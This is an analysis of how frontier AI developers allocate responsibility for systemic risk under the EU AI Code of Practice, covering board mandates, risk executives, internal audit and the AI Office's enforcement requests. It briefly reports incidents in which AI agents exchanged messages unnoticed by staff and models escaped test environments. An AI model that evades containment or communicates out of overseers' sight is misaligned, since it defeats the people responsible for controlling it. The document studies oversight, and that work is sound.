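- **Ownership** goes to the Head of Research or Head of Product, who manages the systemic risks and the response to serious incidents. Operational managers below this person each track particular risks.
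- **Support and monitoring** goes to a Chief Risk Officer or a vice president for safety and security. This executive conducts risk assessments and makes sure the processes work, but neither owns the risk nor runs research or product development.
- **Assurance** goes to the Head of Internal Audit, who is independent of the executives and reports directly to the board. The auditors can interview researchers, attend meetings and commission outside audits.

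The entries on ownership and monitoring follow the Code closely. The other two are stricter than the presumption, which has no rule on how often a committee meets or what its members know. METR also restores the rule that internal audit must be independent of the executives, which the Code's drafters dropped in July 2025. A company that copied the whole clause and carried it out would therefore comfortably exceed the Code's standard on these points.

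METR's clause on resources says the people with these responsibilities should be able to find out, for example, whether unreleased models are far more capable than the public realises, how much computing power goes to secret internal projects, and which worrying behaviours staff have noticed and fixed before release. An overseer at OpenAI who regularly asked about such behaviours might have heard in June 2026 about the agents that staff had caught exchanging messages in May. METR proposes that outside experts answer such questions at least every quarter and that employees comment anonymously on the resulting report. The company would give the report privately to the board and the relevant governments.

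Quarterly outside reports would be expensive, and no developer has publicly adopted the whole scheme. The basic allocation would take up about a page.

### What would close the gaps

**A written mandate for a board committee** is the easiest of the main changes. The board would pass a resolution or amend a charter to make one committee responsible for supervising how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft already have committees that could take this on, and Amazon and SpaceX, which owns xAI, could do the same. The main demand is on directors' time. Four serious meetings a year on AI risk would be a real burden for Alphabet's three committee members, who already sit on two committees together.

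Directors may also worry that a written duty makes them easier to sue if they neglect it. They may be right, but if the duty isn't written down, outsiders have little reason to believe that anyone performs it. Alphabet's board had a better objection, that one committee cannot supervise everything AI affects. A mandate limited to the Code's systemic risks would address this by leaving the rest to the full board.

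The most useful change at Anthropic and OpenAI would be to appoint an executive outside research and product. The salary would be a minor expense, but the executive would also need people who can test models, enough computing power to do it, and early access to what the research teams are building, all of which compete with the development of the next model. At Google, staff feared that testers would be less well informed if they were moved away from the Gemini teams.

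The Code does not require a company to accept that loss, because the ban on combining roles applies only to the executive, not their staff. Testers could still sit with the researchers while the risk executive set their priorities, pay and promotions. The research leaders would lose some control over staff they rely on, and would probably object. They would still own the risk and could stop a training run on technical grounds, so the company would keep their expertise.

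**An internal audit function for systemic risk** would cost more and take longer. Google and Microsoft can have their existing auditors cover the subject. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may have auditors for accounts or security, but few auditors know how to judge a test for dangerous capabilities. The Code's phrase "or equivalent" leaves room for an outside firm to do much of the work, as long as someone at the company is responsible for reporting the results to the overseers.

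The strongest objection is that auditors need a standard, and the science of testing AI models is not yet developed enough to provide one. An auditor could confirm that staff ran every planned test without knowing whether the tests were any good. METR's example partly addresses this by separating compliance with the framework from the adequacy of the framework and the processes behind it. An auditor could begin with compliance by checking whether testers had the time the plan allowed, whether anyone recorded objections to a release, and how long a warning took to reach an executive. The last check requires no expertise in machine learning, and at OpenAI the result would have been alarming well before the Hugging Face breach.

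**Staff for part-time overseers** matter most to Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose members have other jobs. Two or three analysts with access to internal risk documents would cost little compared with a training run. A company might object that the analysts would duplicate the safety teams' work, spread sensitive information and slowly draw the overseers into management. It can limit these problems by letting the analysts read documents and ask questions but not approve anything. Alphabet's committee can already hire advisers at the company's expense, and the OpenAI Foundation's board has the legal authority to require the company to provide staff.

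Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI could each state in one sentence which legal entity signed the Code and which one provides their models in the EU. Outsiders could then tell whose management body Measure 8.2 applies to. Naming a representative is not enough, because a representative deals with the authorities for a provider outside the EU and is not the provider.

When OpenAI named its Irish subsidiary, it drew attention to the fact that the executives who run its research may have no position there. A company might prefer not to name its subsidiary for this reason, particularly if it expects to reorganise. The better solution is for the subsidiary to name the group executives and committees that act for it, and for an agreement within the group to require them to act on its behalf.

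A board could consider both the mandate and the named entity at one ordinary meeting, while a working audit function might take a year to set up. The AI companies should probably appoint the separate executive first, because the events of 2026 showed a failure to pass warnings between teams more clearly than a shortage of committees.

### The case for keeping unusual structures

The proposals could push every developer towards a bank-like structure. A company may reasonably object that the Code does not require this, since it names specific posts only in the optional presumption. The general duty in Measure 8.1 is flexible and does not forbid giving one person both ownership and monitoring.

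Unusual bodies can also be stronger than the standard ones. OpenAI's committee can halt a release and Anthropic's Trust can replace most of the directors, while an ordinary risk committee often has neither power. Conventional posts can have little influence in practice, and a company required to appoint a Chief Risk Officer might choose someone its researchers ignore. Anthropic could argue that its Responsible Scaling Officer, quarterly reports to the board on suspected breaches and outside reviews that the Trust can request clearly allocate responsibility, though in an unfamiliar way.

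This argument is sound about which people and bodies a company chooses, but weaker where a task is assigned to nobody. The general duty still requires a company to define all four responsibilities, and a structure cannot be suitable for assurance if nobody has to report on whether the risk processes are adequate. The general duty does not forbid combining ownership and monitoring, but Measure 8.3 counts the independence of risk staff as a sign of a healthy risk culture, so a company that combines them would need a good explanation.

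*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats governance as one of four parts of risk management, alongside finding, analysing and reducing risks. It criticises AI companies for often lacking the systematic rigour of other high-risk industries, which is a reason to borrow from those industries. A company that departs from established practice should therefore be able to explain how its own arrangement serves the same purpose.

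Anthropic could keep its Trust and OpenAI its Safety and Security Committee, unusual as these bodies are. Each company could add a risk executive and an auditor under its existing body without taking any power from it. The argument for flexibility is stronger for a small developer, because several separate posts might absorb a large share of its senior staff.

### The AI Office's powers and first requests

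Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to require documents, test models itself, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that these tests can take place before a model's release. Fines can reach €15 million, or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for companies whose turnover exceeds €500 million.

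Lacking a risk committee would not in itself justify a fine, since Article 55 does not mention committees. A Signatory that neglected Commitment 8 would have weaker evidence that it complied with the Act, and the AI Office could then examine its risk management directly. Governance would become a legal problem if the Office found that poor allocation of responsibilities had led to inadequate testing, weak safeguards or late incident reports.

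The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August, on the 29th according to Mondaq and on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he may have had better access to the documents. He reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions on Article 55.

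Ignoring a "simple" request may still be risky. Mondaq says companies need not answer simple requests about certain AI systems, but it treats requests to providers of general-purpose models separately and describes fines for ignoring them or giving misleading answers. Mätzler also reads the requests as a sign that the Office expected providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, Commitment 8 could become a benchmark even for Meta, although the Act lets non-signatories show compliance by other adequate means.

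The Commission sharpened its language after the agent incidents. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a recall is the Act's strongest remedy and that the Commission had not previously raised it publicly over specific incidents.

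In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the Act's scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin reports that the security questions covered whether the environments in which the models run can contain them. The public descriptions of the requests do not mention board committees or risk executives.

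On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents to the Office, which lends some support to the account of a formal filing by OpenAI. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing.

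Her last remark concerns governance, although the questions do not. If a company cannot count its own incidents, the AI Office has reason to ask who was supposed to monitor the agents and to whom that person reported. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the Code, Signatories must keep records of the key decisions in their risk processes and provide them on request. The Office could therefore ask OpenAI who allowed its tests to restart on 7 July, which the company has not made public.

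The Code also requires signatories to reassess their Frameworks early, even without an order from the AI Office, if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are unacceptable. Because Frameworks allocate responsibilities, a thorough reassessment at OpenAI or Anthropic should cover whether the right people received the warnings.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission's action as an investigation, but Virkkunen did not announce one in November. She said that enforcement begins with requests for information and that investigations are also possible. If a provider's answers are unsatisfactory, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself and then require corrective measures or limit the model's availability.

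The dispute over whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment could slow this down. The Commission's broad interpretation could lead to its first legal clashes with the companies, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Even if the companies won, they would still have to manage the systemic risks of models already on the market, so the AI Office could continue to ask who is responsible for this.

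Businesses that build on a general-purpose model can also prompt an inquiry by complaining to the AI Office about its provider, including about systemic risk, according to Mondaq. Help Net Security reports that the Office's general complaints tool doesn't cover these providers' duties. In the same article, Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expected more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year. He thought the greater danger for companies was an order to stop using a system until they could prove compliance. Such an order could make a company reorganise its risk management faster than a fine would.

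### American commitments and the Code's assurance role

Four of the Code's Signatories in the table, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, also signed the White House accord of September 2026. The accord provides for outside audits of the companies' controls, with reports to an independent board committee. If the companies carry out these provisions, they will come close to assurance under the Code, because the findings would go to people who supervise the executives.

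To meet the Code's condition, the auditor's task would have to widen to cover how the company finds and judges risks as well as how well its controls work. A company's controls may work perfectly against the risks it has identified, yet the company may still miss a risk it never looked for. Someone would also have to be responsible for the assurance as a whole, supported by an internal audit function or equivalent. Since the accord has no legal force, a published auditor's report would be much better evidence than a signature.

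Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's four embedded assessors could count towards external assurance if they report to the Safety and Security Committee and not only to the executives. With their access, they may notice problems that an auditor who visits once a year would miss.

Illinois can enforce its audit law, unlike the accord and the evaluator pledges. An Illinois audit would count towards assurance if the auditor examined whether the company's whole process for systemic risk was adequate and the findings reached the overseers. An audit that only checked whether a company had followed its own published policy would not assess adequacy, and neither does Anthropic's annual procedural review. A developer could commission one audit broad enough for Illinois, the accord and the Code, and have the auditor present it to the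 board committee before sending it to any regulator.
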